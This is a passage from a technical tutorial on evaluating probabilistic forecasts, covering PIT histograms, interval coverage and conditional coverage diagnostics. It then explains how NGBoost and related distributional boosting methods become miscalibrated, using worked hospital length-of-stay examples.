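over the $n$ cases, and bar $j$ of $J$ has height $\bar F(j/J)-\bar F((j-1)/J)$. The result equals the average of the randomised histogram over all possible draws.

Without the adjustment, a correct forecast can look biased. *The Probability Integral Transform (PIT)*, a tutorial for the Python package scores, simulates normal outcomes, replaces every negative value with zero, and gives the forecaster the correct distribution. With plain PIT values, about 19% of cases fall in the top tenth, and an analyst would conclude that the forecasts are too low. With the adjustment, the histogram is flat. Roesler and colleagues made the same kind of adjustment for the spikes at 0 and 89 days. The adjustment applies only to jumps in the predictive distribution, however. If a model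 predicts a smooth normal distribution for an outcome that has a spike, its PIT values need no adjustment, and any pile-up in the histogram reflects a real fault in the model.

Some methods return a sample of values instead of a formula for $F$. If 100 draws come from the true distribution, a continuous outcome is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 gaps between and beyond them. When the draws are treated as a distribution with a jump of 1% at each draw, a PIT histogram with twenty bins has six gaps in one end bin and five in every other bin. That end bin is therefore about a fifth too high, even though the draws come from the true distribution. The scores tutorial shows this effect. A rank histogram avoids it by counting how often the outcome takes each rank among the draws. Meteorologists developed it for sets of weather simulations, and Gneiting and colleagues also suggest it for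 samples from Bayesian models.

### Coverage at many levels

An outcome lies inside the central interval with nominal level $c$ exactly when its PIT value is within $c/2$ of one half. If $\hat G(p)$ is the share of PIT values up to $p$, the coverage at level $c$ is therefore

$$\hat G\Big(\frac{1+c}{2}\Big)-\hat G\Big(\frac{1-c}{2}\Big).$$

In a histogram with twenty bins, the 18 central bins give the coverage of the 90% interval and the 10 central bins that of the 50% interval. A coverage curve plots this number against $c$, and a calibrated model stays on the diagonal. Roesler and colleagues used 18 levels from 10% to 95%. For the three models in the table above, five points on the curve are:

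| Nominal level | Std. dev. 0.8 | Std. dev. 1.25 | Mean 0.3 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.1% | 60.1% | 48.1% |
| 80% | 69.5% | 89.1% | 78.0% |
| 90% | 81.2% | 96.0% | 88.5% |
| 95% | 88.3% | 98.6% | 94.0% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 99.9% | 98.7% |

The gap between nominal and actual coverage varies with the level. For the model with standard deviation 0.8, the gap is largest at a nominal level of about 73%, where coverage is 10.8 percentage points too low. At 99%, the gap is only 2.9 points, but the model misses four times as many outcomes as it should, compared with fewer than twice as many at 90%. The miss rate is therefore more useful than the gap to a user who cares about rare extremes.

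The curve also loses information. It folds the histogram in the middle and adds the two halves, so a surplus on one side can cancel a deficit on the other. The third model's 90% interval covers 88.5% of outcomes, close to the nominal level, but 8.9% of outcomes fall below the interval and only 2.6% above it. A hospital that plans by the 95% quantile would therefore reserve too many days. Reporting misses below and above separately avoids this problem, as does plotting $\hat G(p)$ against $p$. That plot, which *scores* calls a PIT diagram, contains everything in the coverage curve and also shows the direction of a bias.

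### Summary numbers

With many models and datasets, nobody can look at every histogram, so people reduce it to one number. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between $\hat G$ and the diagonal,

$$D=\max_p\,|\hat G(p)-p| .$$

The alpha score is the area between them, $\int_0^1|\hat G(p)-p|\,dp$. It exists in two versions. In the one just given, lower is better, while the reversed version runs from 0 to 1 with higher values better, so a reported alpha score means little until one knows which version it is. The mean absolute coverage error averages the distance between coverage and nominal level over a chosen set of levels. For the three models, with all levels from 0 to 100% counted equally, the numbers are:

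| Model | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | Alpha score (lower is better) | Mean absolute coverage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Std. dev. 0.8 | 0.054 | 0.035 | 7.0 points |
| Std. dev. 1.25 | 0.054 | 0.035 | 7.0 points |
| Mean 0.3 too high | 0.119 | 0.084 | 1.4 points |

The first two rows are identical, although one model is overconfident and the other underconfident. The ranking also depends on the measure. The biased model is the worst by the first two measures but by far the best by the third, because central intervals hide most of its bias. Coverage error also depends on which levels are averaged. Over just the 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, the narrow model's error is 8.7 points instead of 7.0.

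The mean and variance of the PIT values are a useful supplement because they indicate the direction of miscalibration. Calibrated PIT values have a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. A higher variance usually points to distributions that are too narrow, as in the example with standard deviation 0.8, where the variance is 0.104. A mean below 1/2 points to forecasts that are too high, as with the biased model, whose PIT values have a mean of 0.42.

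The size of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance $D$ is usually more informative than whether the model passes a test based on it. With $n$ independent cases, the test rejects uniformity at the 5% level if $D$ exceeds about $1.36/\sqrt n$. That threshold is 0.043 for 1,000 cases but 0.0033 for the 168,750 test patients in New Zealand, and almost no useful model has PIT values that close to uniform. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* says that the Anderson–Darling test, a related test that gives more weight to the ends of the histogram, penalises slight deviations so heavily that it is hard to compare models.

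### How precise a coverage estimate is

Coverage on a test set is a proportion, so its standard error with $n$ independent cases is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-c)}{n}},$$

where $c$ is the true coverage. At 90% and 1,000 cases this is 0.95 percentage points, and a perfectly calibrated model will show between about 88.1% and 91.9% in 19 of 20 test sets. A measured 89% is no evidence of undercoverage. The 81% in the running example is more than nine standard errors away from 90%, so 1,000 cases settle that question easily. With 100 cases the standard error is 3 points, and with 10,000 it is 0.3.

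The bars of the histogram fluctuate too. If the forecasts are calibrated, each of ten bars should hold about 100 of 1,000 cases, with a standard deviation of 9.5. A count from about 81 to 119 is therefore unremarkable for a single bar, and the chance that at least one of the ten falls outside that range is roughly 40%. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, even the ideal forecaster's 50% intervals contained 51.2% of 10,000 outcomes, which is 2.4 standard errors too many, by chance alone.

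These figures assume independent cases. If the 1,000 cases are ten admissions each of 100 patients, and misses for the same patient have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error rises from 0.95 to 1.3 points. Forecasts made on the same day can also be dependent, because one unexpected event can shift all their outcomes in the same direction. The formula also accounts only for sampling variation in the test set, and not for the change in the model's true coverage if it were retrained on a new sample.

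### What a flat histogram can hide

The four forecasters in the previous section showed that PIT values can be uniform even when the predictive distributions are wrong. The running example shows how easily this can happen in practice. Suppose outcomes follow $N(0,1)$ for all patients, but the model states a standard deviation of 0.8 for women and 1.25 for men, with equally many of each. Averaging the first two columns of the histogram table gives 10.4%, 9.5%, 9.8%, 10.1% and 10.2% for the five bins from either end to the middle, so the histogram looks flat. The 90% intervals cover 81% of outcomes for women and 96% for men, but 88.6% overall, which is within one and a half standard errors of 90% with 1,000 test cases. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.008, which would exceed the test's threshold only with about 30,000 cases.

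Opposite biases in two groups can look like distributions that are too narrow. If the stated mean is 0.3 too high for women and 0.3 too low for men, the pooled histogram has 11.0% of the values in each end tenth and about 9.6% in each of the middle ones. An analyst who responded to this slight U shape by widening all the distributions would leave both biases in place.

A marginal calibration plot is an extra check that takes little computation. At each threshold, it subtracts the observed share of outcomes up to that threshold from the average stated probability. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, it revealed the flaws in the unfocused forecaster and Hamill's three students. But it misses some flaws too, since the climatological forecaster passes it.

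### Coverage in groups

The direct remedy is to repeat the checks within groups, for example by age, hospital or the model's predicted spread. *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012), a paper on peak wind speeds, describes a PIT histogram restricted to cases where the forecast gave a high probability of extreme events.

The groups used to check coverage must depend only on what was known before the outcome, meaning the features and the forecast. Suppose a model's predictive distribution is correctly $N(0,1)$ for every patient. Its central 90% intervals run from −1.645 to 1.645, so coverage is zero among patients whose outcomes fall outside that range, even though the forecasts are calibrated. Some published measures group cases by outcome anyway. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller et al., 2025) applied one of them to intervals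 built from the true quantiles and found a large violation where there was none.

Grouping by predicted spread is a good first choice because it does not require deciding which features matter, and it comes closer to checking auto-calibration than the pooled histogram does. In the example with women and men, it reveals the problem because the intervals for people with a predicted standard deviation of 0.8 contain the outcome too rarely. If the model predicts the same spread for everyone, as the simplest boosted model does, there is only one group, and one has to group by features instead.

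Coverage estimates from small groups are noisy. With 50 cases, the standard error of 90% coverage is 4.2 percentage points. If we split 1,000 test cases into 20 such groups, the lowest coverage among them will average about 82% even for a perfect model, and the average absolute gap from 90% will be over 3 points. Both results could be mistaken for miscalibration if we ignore sampling noise.

Checking coverage within groups can also miss a real problem. Braun and colleagues simulated cases with eight features, only the first of which affected the spread of the outcome, and gave every case an interval of the same width. Coverage at individual feature values differed from the nominal 90% by 9.8 points on average. They then grouped 1,500 test cases with a standard clustering algorithm and measured the average gap between group coverage and 90%. The gap was 1.6 points for the equal-width intervals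 and 1.4 points for intervals based on the true quantiles. The clustering used all eight features, so each cluster mixed cases with very different values of the first feature.

### Worst-slab coverage

Instead of fixing the groups, one can search for the worst one. Worst-slab coverage, from *Knowing what you know* (2020), does this with slices of the feature space. Choose a direction $v$, which amounts to a weighted sum of the features, and take all cases for which this sum lies between two limits:

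$$S_{v,a,b}=\{x:\ a\le v^\top x\le b\}.$$

A slab is the set of cases whose features, projected onto one direction, fall between two limits. Worst-slab coverage is the lowest coverage in any slab that contains at least a given share of the cases. Trying every direction is impossible, so *Knowing what you know* draws 1,000 at random and finds the limits that give the lowest coverage for each.

Using the same test cases to find the worst slab and to measure its coverage makes the estimate too low. As with the 20 groups above, the lowest of many noisy estimates is low partly by chance, and here the search covers thousands of overlapping slabs. In a simulation by Braun and colleagues, worst-slab coverage was 74% for constant-width intervals and 79% for intervals built from the true quantiles. A reader who saw only the 79% would conclude that perfect intervals fail badly for some patients. The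 measure was still misleading with 50,000 test cases.

*Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020) removes this bias by splitting the test data. The search uses, say, 25% of the cases, and the other 75% are used to estimate coverage in the slab it finds. Because those cases played no part in choosing the slab, their coverage is right on average if conditional coverage is right, even if the search went badly. But a poor search may miss the true worst slab, so a good result does not establish that conditional coverage holds. The paper therefore also looks at coverage for given values of single features.

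In *TABRELIBENCH*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a held-out version of worst-slab coverage, along with overall coverage and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, on 81 regression datasets. They found that the coverage measures, especially worst-slab coverage, changed substantially with the random split of the data, so a value from a single split is not very reliable. Slabs also work poorly with categorical features, because a weighted sum of hospital codes, for example, has no natural meaning.

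### Training a model to find the misses

A slab is a crude classifier that separates cases with suspect coverage from the rest using one weighted sum of the features and two limits. Braun and colleagues replace it with a good classifier. They set $Z$ to 1 for each test case whose interval contained the outcome and to 0 otherwise, then train a model $h$ to predict $Z$ from the features. If the intervals have 90% coverage at every feature value, the best possible prediction is 0.9 for every case. So if a classifier has a better expected score on new cases than the constant 0.9, under a proper scoring rule, conditional coverage must be wrong somewhere.

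The size of the improvement measures how wrong it is. The version they recommend by default comes down to a simple average over $m$ cases:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i\,\big(Z_i-0.9\big),\qquad s_i=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } h(X_i)>0.9\\ -1 & \text{if } h(X_i)<0.9.\end{cases}$$

Where the classifier predicts overcoverage, each case adds the excess over 90%, and where it predicts undercoverage, each case adds the shortfall. In the example with women and men, a classifier that detects the difference between the sexes gets an average of $\tfrac12(8.8+6.0)=7.4$ points, which is the mean absolute gap between conditional coverage and 90%. If it put a random fifth of the cases on the wrong side, their contributions would change sign and the average would drop to 4.5 points. A classifier that guessed at random would get about zero. The expected result can never exceed the true gap, provided that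 $h$ was not trained on the cases it scores. Braun and colleagues ensure this with five-fold cross-validation on the test cases.

In their simulation with eight features and 1,500 test cases, the estimate was 9.1 points for the constant-width intervals, close to the true 9.8, and −0.5 for the intervals with the true quantiles. It distinguished the two cases, which clusters and slabs had failed to do. Overcoverage and undercoverage can also be estimated separately, which is useful because overcoverage means the intervals are wider than necessary, while undercoverage means they contain the outcome less often than stated.

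The quality of the classifier matters. Braun and colleagues compared several on the eight largest regression datasets of a public benchmark, using constant-width intervals around a predicted mean. Since the method underestimates the gap on average, a larger estimate indicates a better classifier. They expressed each estimate as a share of the largest one that any classifier found on the dataset with any number of test cases:

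| Method | Average share of the largest estimate | Seconds per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL (neural network pretrained on many tables) | 73% | 16.0, with a graphics processor |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 70% | 20.2 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 69% | 2.4 |
| Random forest | 67% | 4.4 |
| Clusters of similar cases | 34% | 0.2 |

They suggest LightGBM as the default because it is fast and nearly as good as the best. Clusters often detected almost nothing.

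Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, start from the same idea but use the classifier's output differently. They estimate the coverage probability for each case, adjust these estimates to match observed frequencies, and average their distance from the nominal level to get an index. Sorting the estimates from lowest to highest gives a profile curve, which is more informative than a single average. For the women and men, the curve would step from 81% to 96% halfway along. A sharp drop at the left end would reveal a small group with very poor coverage. The weakness of the index is that it counts noise in the classifier's estimates as miscalibration, so even perfect intervals tend to score above zero.

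The noise matters less for choosing between methods, as long as it affects all of them about equally. Zhou and colleagues ranked nine ways of constructing intervals in four simulated settings, each with 2,000 cases, half for building the intervals and half for the check. They then compared this ranking with the one by true conditional coverage, using a rank correlation that gives the top places more weight. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.90.

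Boosted trees can check a predicted mean in much the same way. Gatti splits off two sets of cases that the original model has not seen. The first set, together with the original training data, serves to fit a new boosted model as a benchmark. Where the benchmark predicts more than the original model, the original is probably too low, and where it predicts less, probably too high. This gives each feature value $x$ a weight $g(x)$, positive in the first situation and negative in the second. The second set supplies the test. With $\hat\mu$ as the original model's predicted mean, compute

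$$Z_i=\big(Y_i-\hat\mu(X_i)\big)\,g(X_i),\qquad T=\frac{\bar Z}{S_Z/\sqrt n},$$

where $\bar Z$ and $S_Z$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $Z_i$. If the predicted means are right for all feature values, $T$ is approximately standard normal, so a value beyond ±1.96 is evidence of miscalibration at the 5% level. A bad benchmark makes the test weak but does not cause false alarms, because the weights were fixed before the test cases came in. To test auto-calibration of the mean instead, Gatti lets the weight depend only on the predicted mean.

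Earlier tests of this kind required the analyst to choose several weight functions in advance, and they lost power as the number of functions grew. Learning a single function from the data avoids that trade-off. Gatti tried the new tests on 500,000 synthetic car insurance policies, for which the true claim frequencies are known, and found that they had high power. But they check only the mean, so the model with standard deviation 0.8, whose mean is right, would pass.

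The same test works for coverage if the hit-or-miss indicator replaces $Y$ and 0.9 replaces $\hat\mu(X)$. With weights of +1 and −1, the test's numerator is then the average that Braun and colleagues compute. In the example with women and men, a classifier that has learned the role of sex needs only about 140 further test cases to detect the problem with 80% probability, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the pooled PIT values needs tens of thousands.

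## Boosted trees that fit the parameters of a distribution

The most direct way to get a distribution from boosted trees is to choose a family of distributions, such as the normal, and have the trees predict its parameters for each case. When such a model is miscalibrated, the cause is usually how it learns those parameters. NGBoost is a good model to start with because every step has a simple formula for the normal family.

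### NGBoost step by step

The user of NGBoost chooses a family of distributions, a proper scoring rule and a type of base learner, usually a small tree. For example, the user might choose the normal family, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the log score. NGBoost then works with $\log\sigma$ instead of $\sigma$, so the standard deviation stays positive whatever values the trees add to $\log\sigma$.

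It begins by giving every case the same distribution, the one with the best total score on the training outcomes. For the four patients in the first section, who stayed 2, 4, 6 and 12 days, this is a normal distribution with mean 6 and variance 14, so $\sigma=3.74$.

Each round then computes the gradient of the score for every case. With $r=y-\mu$ for the residual, the two derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{LogS}}{\partial\mu}=-\frac{r}{\sigma^2},\qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{LogS}}{\partial\log\sigma}=1-\frac{r^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

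For the 80-year-old, $r=6$ and the derivatives are −0.43 and −1.57. Moving against the gradient would raise the mean by 0.43 days and $\log\sigma$ by 1.57, each multiplied by the learning rate. These two steps are on unrelated scales. If the hospital recorded stays in hours, the step for the mean would be 0.018 hours, 576 times shorter than 0.43 days, while the step for $\log\sigma$ would not change.

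The natural gradient removes this dependence by measuring a step by how much it changes the distribution. A shift of one day in the mean is a large change if $\sigma$ is half a day and a small one if $\sigma$ is ten days. NGBoost multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information, which is the average of the squared gradient when outcomes follow the stated distribution. (With several parameters it is a matrix.) For the normal family it is $1/\sigma^2$ for the mean and 2 for $\log\sigma$, with no cross term, so the natural gradient is

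$$\Big(-r,\ \ \tfrac12\big(1-r^2/\sigma^2\big)\Big).$$

For the 80-year-old this gives −6 and −0.79. Here are the steps against both gradients for all four patients:

| Age | Residual | Ordinary, mean | Ordinary, $\log\sigma$ | Natural, mean | Natural, $\log\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −4 | −0.29 | 0.14 | −4 | 0.07 |
| 50 | −2 | −0.14 | −0.71 | −2 | −0.36 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.50 |
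| 80 | 6 | 0.43 | 1.57 | 6 | 0.79 |

NGBoost fits one tree to each of the two natural-gradient columns. If the trees have a single split, both separate the 80-year-old from the rest. The leaf values are −2 and 6 for the mean, as in ordinary boosting, and −0.26 and 0.79 for $\log\sigma$.

NGBoost next searches for a single step size $\rho$, shared by all cases and both parameters. Duan and colleagues start at $\rho=1$ and halve it until the total score improves. Here $\rho=1$ already improves the score, from 10.95 to 9.44. NGBoost then scales the step down by a learning rate, typically 0.1 or 0.01, and adds it. With a rate of 0.1, the predicted mean and standard deviation become 5.8 and 3.64 for the three younger patients, and 6.6 and 4.05 for the 80-year-old.

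The 80-year-old's spread went up because the mean is still wrong, even though one patient is no evidence of a wide spread. For small learning rates $\eta$, the step for $\log\sigma$ amounts to moving the variance a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the squared residual, and the mean moves the same fraction of the way towards the outcome. As the mean gets closer to the outcome, the squared residual falls, and the variance then falls too.

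### Why the ordinary gradient favours lucky cases

We follow the 70-year-old and the 80-year-old for 300 rounds at a learning rate of 0.01, assuming that each has their own leaf and that every full step is accepted.

| Gradient | 70-year-old (stayed 6 days) | 80-year-old (stayed 12 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | mean 6.0, std. dev. 0.19 | mean 6.6, std. dev. 5.5 |
| Natural | mean 6.0, std. dev. 0.83 | mean 11.7, std. dev. 1.5 |

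The initial mean happens to equal the 70-year-old's outcome, so the ordinary gradient quickly shrinks this patient's spread. For the 80-year-old, it widens the spread instead of correcting the mean. The step for the mean is $r/\sigma^2$, so a wider spread makes the next correction smaller.

In a real ensemble the two patients share trees, which makes the problem worse. After those 300 rounds, an error of one day in the mean produces a gradient of 29 for a case with the 70-year-old's spread and 0.03 for one with the 80-year-old's. Each tree is split to separate large gradients from small ones, so its splits depend almost entirely on cases whose means were about right from the start. Duan and colleagues saw this on a toy dataset, where the model overfitted the cases near the initial mean and underfitted those at both ends.

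They also compared four versions of the algorithm on ten standard datasets. These are the average log scores on test data for six of them (lower is better):

| Dataset | Cases | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient | Second-order steps | Constant variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 0.20 | 3.29 | 4.11 | 2.02 |
| Energy | 768 | 0.60 | 3.24 | 3.64 | 0.68 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 3.04 | 3.94 | 4.21 | 3.22 |
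| Kin8nm | 8,192 | −0.49 | −0.52 | 0.10 | −0.37 |
| Power | 9,568 | 2.79 | 3.79 | 4.11 | 2.66 |
| Protein | 45,730 | 2.81 | 3.04 | 3.23 | 2.86 |

A gap of 0.9, as between the first two versions on Concrete, means that the better model assigned about 2.5 times as much density to the outcome in a typical case. Letting the spread vary was worse than a constant variance on seven of the ten datasets with the ordinary gradient, but better on nine with the natural gradient, although four of those nine differences were within the standard errors. So the natural gradient clearly matters here, and a variable spread helps a lot on some datasets and hardly at all on others.

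### XGBoostLSS and LightGBMLSS

XGBoost and LightGBM are the standard fast libraries for boosted trees. *XGBoostLSS* (2019) extended XGBoost to predict whole distributions, and *Distributional Gradient Boosting Machines* (März and Kneib, 2022) describes a common framework for both libraries. LSS stands for location, scale and shape. As in NGBoost, the user picks a family of distributions, the model starts from the single distribution that best fits all cases, and each round grows one tree per parameter.

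The difference is in how they scale the steps. XGBoost and LightGBM use the second derivative of the loss, so a leaf's value for one parameter is

$$-\frac{\sum g_i}{\sum h_i+\lambda},$$

where $g_i$ and $h_i$ are the first and second derivatives for the cases in the leaf and $\lambda$ is a penalty that keeps leaf values small. For the mean of a normal, $h=1/\sigma^2$, which is the Fisher information. For $\log\sigma$, however, $h=2r^2/\sigma^2$, which depends on the outcome. Its average is 2 if the stated spread is right, so in a large leaf the two methods nearly agree. In a leaf with a single case whose residual is a tenth of $\sigma$, the natural step for $\log\sigma$ is −0.5 and the second-order step without a penalty is −49.5. The penalty and a minimum leaf size are therefore more than fine-tuning in these libraries.

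Unlike XGBoostLSS, the second-order version that Duan and colleagues tested used the second derivatives of both parameters jointly, so its poor result in the table need not apply to XGBoostLSS. Chevalier and Côté (2025), in *From Point to probabilistic gradient boosting for claim frequency and severity prediction*, compared the actual packages on insurance data. With a lognormal distribution for claim size (the logarithm of the claim is normal), XGBoostLSS and NGBoost tied for the best average CRPS rank over five datasets. NGBoost did better with a gamma distribution, which is also used for positive amounts. XGBoostLSS was faster, by a factor of 1.3 to 10 when both fitted two parameters to claim counts.

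Second derivatives also fail for some families. The Laplace distribution has density $\frac{1}{2b}e^{-|y-\mu|/b}$, so the second derivative of its log score with respect to $\mu$ is zero except at $\mu = y$. The package xgboost-distribution avoids the problem by using NGBoost's natural gradient inside XGBoost.

The main attraction of the LSS packages is their range of distribution families. StatMixedML's *LightGBMLSS* documentation lists continuous and discrete distributions, mixtures, and distributions with extra probability at zero. It also warns that fitting can be slow or fail to converge if the derivatives for different parameters differ greatly in size, and suggests using the built-in stabilization or dividing the outcome by a constant such as 100.

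The units matter most if one trains on the CRPS. According to StatMixedML's *API references*, the package then sets every second derivative to 1. For a normal distribution, the derivative of the CRPS with respect to the mean lies between −1 and 1. Without stabilization, correcting a mean that is 6 days off therefore takes at least 600 rounds at a learning rate of 0.01, or 14,400 if the stays are measured in hours.

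### Spreads that shrink around memorized cases

With enough rounds, any of these models can improve its training score without learning anything. The three-level trees that Duan and colleagues used can give each of the four patients a separate leaf. After 500 rounds at a learning rate of 0.01, NGBoost would predict a stay of 11.96 days for the 80-year-old, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 days. After 1,000 rounds, the standard deviation would be just over an hour. Once the residual is practically zero, each further round lowers $\log\sigma$ by 0.005 and improves the log score by the same amount, without limit. Squared-error boosting also memorizes training cases, but its error can't go below zero, and the memorization damages only the point prediction.

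Predicted spreads become too small well before the model isolates single patients. Suppose a leaf holds five training cases with normal noise, and the model predicts a normal distribution with their mean and standard deviation. The standard deviation is too low on average because the mean was fitted to the same five outcomes, and the predicted distribution doesn't account for error in the mean. So the 90% intervals contain only 75% of new outcomes. With 20 cases, they contain 87%. März and Kneib state that their framework models noise in the outcome, not uncertainty about the model, and this is also true of NGBoost.

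The problem usually shows up in held-out data. If a new 80-year-old stays 7 days, the model after 500 rounds gets a log score of about 37, while the initial distribution would have scored 2.3. Duan and colleagues therefore set aside 20% of the training cases, chose the number of rounds with the best log score on them, and retrained on all the training cases.

When outcomes are rounded, the log score rewards spikes of density at the recorded values even on held-out data, so held-out data doesn't help prevent them. *Flow Partition Trees* (Angelim, 2026), which builds up densities of any shape, gives an example in which four fifths of the recorded values are 0 and one fifth are 1. Each round adds density at those two values, and the average log-likelihood rises by 0.193 per round indefinitely.

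Angelim's remedy is to score the probability of the rounding interval instead of the density at the recorded value. For a stay of 1 day, this is the probability of a value between 0.5 and 1.5. A normal distribution centred at 1 gives this interval a probability of 95% when $\sigma=0.25$ and almost 100% when $\sigma=0.1$, so shrinking $\sigma$ further barely improves the score.

### Stopping too early

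Stopping too early has the opposite effect. Suppose half of the patients have a true mean stay of 3 days and the other half 9 days, with normal noise of standard deviation 1 in both, and there is so much data that memorization is impossible. The initial distribution has mean 6 and variance 10. Each round at a learning rate of 0.01 moves the means 1% of the way to their targets and the variance 1% of the way to the current mean squared error. That error is still falling, so the variance lags behind it:

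| Rounds | Actual root mean squared error | Stated std. dev. | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.49 | 2.53 | 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.01 | 1.37 | 97% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 92% |

After 300 rounds the means are nearly perfect, but the predicted spread is still more than a third too large. A stopping rule based only on squared error would likely end training too early. *Frugal Bayesian Optimization* (2026) lists NGBoost's default settings as 500 trees and a learning rate of 0.01, which is just about enough in this example.

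Together, the two effects may explain why Santos and colleagues found that uncorrected NGBoost undercovered on several smaller datasets and overcovered on several larger ones. They see this as a sign of fragile distributional assumptions, which may well contribute, but the same number of boosting rounds can also be enough to memorize a small dataset and too few to fit a large one.

Both parameters share one stopping time, but they may need different ones. If the mean depends on the features in a complicated way and the spread hardly depends on them, the trees for the spread start to fit noise while those for the mean are still learning. Cyclic gradient boosting, one of the algorithms that Chevalier and Côté compare, allows a separate depth, learning rate and number of trees for each parameter. They suggest that this may prevent one parameter from overfitting while another is undertrained.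 In their tests it had no clear advantage, and its average CRPS rank was worse than NGBoost's for all three two-parameter families.

The usual stopping rule is also crude. It ends training when the held-out loss has not improved for a fixed number of rounds, called the patience. Hines and Hines (2026), in *ScoreStop*, point out that the patience has no interpretable scale and that held-out losses can be noisy. They use held-out gradients to test at each round whether the current model could already be the best possible one. This test did about as well as the usual rules, so it is an alternative, but there is not yet a reason to switch to it.

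A high learning rate is riskier for the spread than for the mean. An outcome five standard deviations from the mean has a natural step of 12 for $\log\sigma$, so at a learning rate of 0.1 a single such case in its own leaf would more than triple $\sigma$ in one round. *Additive Model Boosting* (2025) shows this instability in a related method that boosts simple additive models, alternating between updates to the mean and the variance. On two datasets with varying spread, the variance part diverged within a few rounds at the larger learning rates.

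Stylpnopoulos, Browell and colleagues (2026) describe a sensible way to tune NGBoost in *Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting*. They fixed the learning rate at 0.05 and stopped adding trees when the held-out CRPS had not improved for 20 rounds. They then kept that number of trees and searched over tree depth and the minimum number of cases per leaf and per split, again by held-out CRPS. They argue that this takes less computation than a joint search and is less likely to overfit the held-out data, but they did not run the joint search for comparison. Their results also don't isolate the effect of depth.

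### The wrong family

The best-fitting parameters still give a wrong distribution if the family is wrong. Suppose the noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, but the model fits a normal distribution. With unlimited data, training on the log score recovers the true mean and variance, and an interval of $\pm z$ standard deviations contains a fraction $1-e^{-\sqrt2\,z}$ of outcomes. Training on the CRPS gives a standard deviation 0.84 times the true one.

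| Nominal level | Coverage, log score | Coverage, CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 55% |
| 80% | 84% | 78% |
| 90% | 90% | 86% |
| 95% | 94% | 90% |
| 99% | 97.4% | 95.3% |

With the log score, the 90% interval has a true coverage of 90.2%, which is nearly right by coincidence. The standard error with 10,000 test cases is 0.3 points, so a check at this level alone would pass the model. Checking the 50% interval would normally reveal the fault with a few hundred cases. The 99% interval misses 2.6 times as many outcomes as it should, so a hospital that used it to plan for rare long stays would see more of them than it had planned for.

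The choice between the scores depends on which part of the distribution matters. The CRPS is less sensitive to extreme outcomes, so it gives a better fit in the centre and a worse one in the tails.

Stylpnopoulos and colleagues test the effect of the distribution's shape on real data, although with a linear model instead of trees. They forecast the price that British electricity traders pay for differences between what they contracted and what they delivered, measured relative to the day-ahead price, which an auction sets in advance for the same delivery period. Around the same point forecasts, they put either a normal distribution with constant variance or the observed distribution of the training residuals. An hour ahead, the normal version had a pinball loss 11.9% higher than a simple quantile-regression benchmark, while the version with observed residuals was 1.8% lower. At 15.5 minutes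 ahead, the normal version was 2.2% lower than the benchmark and the version with observed residuals was 17.1% lower. Neither version's width changes from case to case, so the difference comes entirely from the shape. Extreme prices probably inflate the standard deviation, which makes the central intervals too wide, as in the Laplace example.

The distribution of these prices also has two peaks, one for periods when the grid has a surplus and one for deficits. NGBoost handled this well when given a distribution family that allows two peaks. It predicted the mean and spread of a normal distribution for each state, and the team weighted the two distributions by the predicted probability of each state. Trained on the CRPS and tested on all of 2023, this mixture lowered the pinball loss by 20.2% at 15.5 minutes and 9.6% at one hour, with only small deviations from calibration.

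Ignoring bounds and point masses causes cruder errors. A normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 2 days gives a 16% probability to a negative length of stay. If many patients go home on the day they arrive, it also misses the spike at zero. Checking marginal calibration shows where such errors occur, and Roesler and colleagues did this for NGBoost at every count from 0 to 89 days at home. A lognormal or gamma family rules out negative values, and a zero-adjusted family adds a separate probability for exactly zero.

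If no standard family fits, März and Kneib propose normalizing flows, which transform a simple distribution such as the normal with an increasing function whose coefficients the trees predict for each case. Angelim's method assumes no family. On ten real datasets it had the best average CRPS rank, but its lead over a version of CatBoost, a boosting library whose uncertainty estimates are normal distributions, was not statistically significant. The default configuration of Angelim's method also had the best average rank on the log score. Leaving the shape of the distribution free therefore seems worthwhile, but it may not improve the CRPS much on typical tabular data.

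Predicting more parameters can even make a model worse. Chevalier and Côté also modelled the number of insurance claims with a negative binomial distribution, which has a mean and a dispersion. Boosting models that predicted only the mean and used one dispersion for everyone had average ranks between 2.6 and 5.8 among eleven models, while those that let the dispersion vary with the features ranked between 7.4 and 9.2. For claim sizes under the lognormal family, models with a varying spread ranked better, at 2.2 to 3.8, compared with 8.0 to 9.8 for a constant spread. Varying the dispersion probably hurt the claim-count models because most policies have no claims, so the counts carry little information about how the dispersion varies.

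The family should also match the quantity that users care about, which may not be the recorded outcome. In *Probabilistic Stellar Age Estimation for Gaia XP Stars with NGBoost*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained on more than 90,000 stars whose reference ages have known errors. Standard NGBoost would include those errors in its predicted spread. They changed the log score so that the recorded age has variance $\sigma^2+\sigma_{\text{obs}}^2$, where $\sigma_{\text{obs}}$ is the known error and $\sigma$ describes only the spread of the true age. To support the stated uncertainties, they report that these are generally larger for stars with larger errors. That is encouraging, but it would also be true if every stated standard deviation were twice as large. A PIT histogram would show whether the uncertainties are the right size, provided it uses the combined variance, because the test ages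 contain the same kind of error.

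## Other ways to get a predictive distribution

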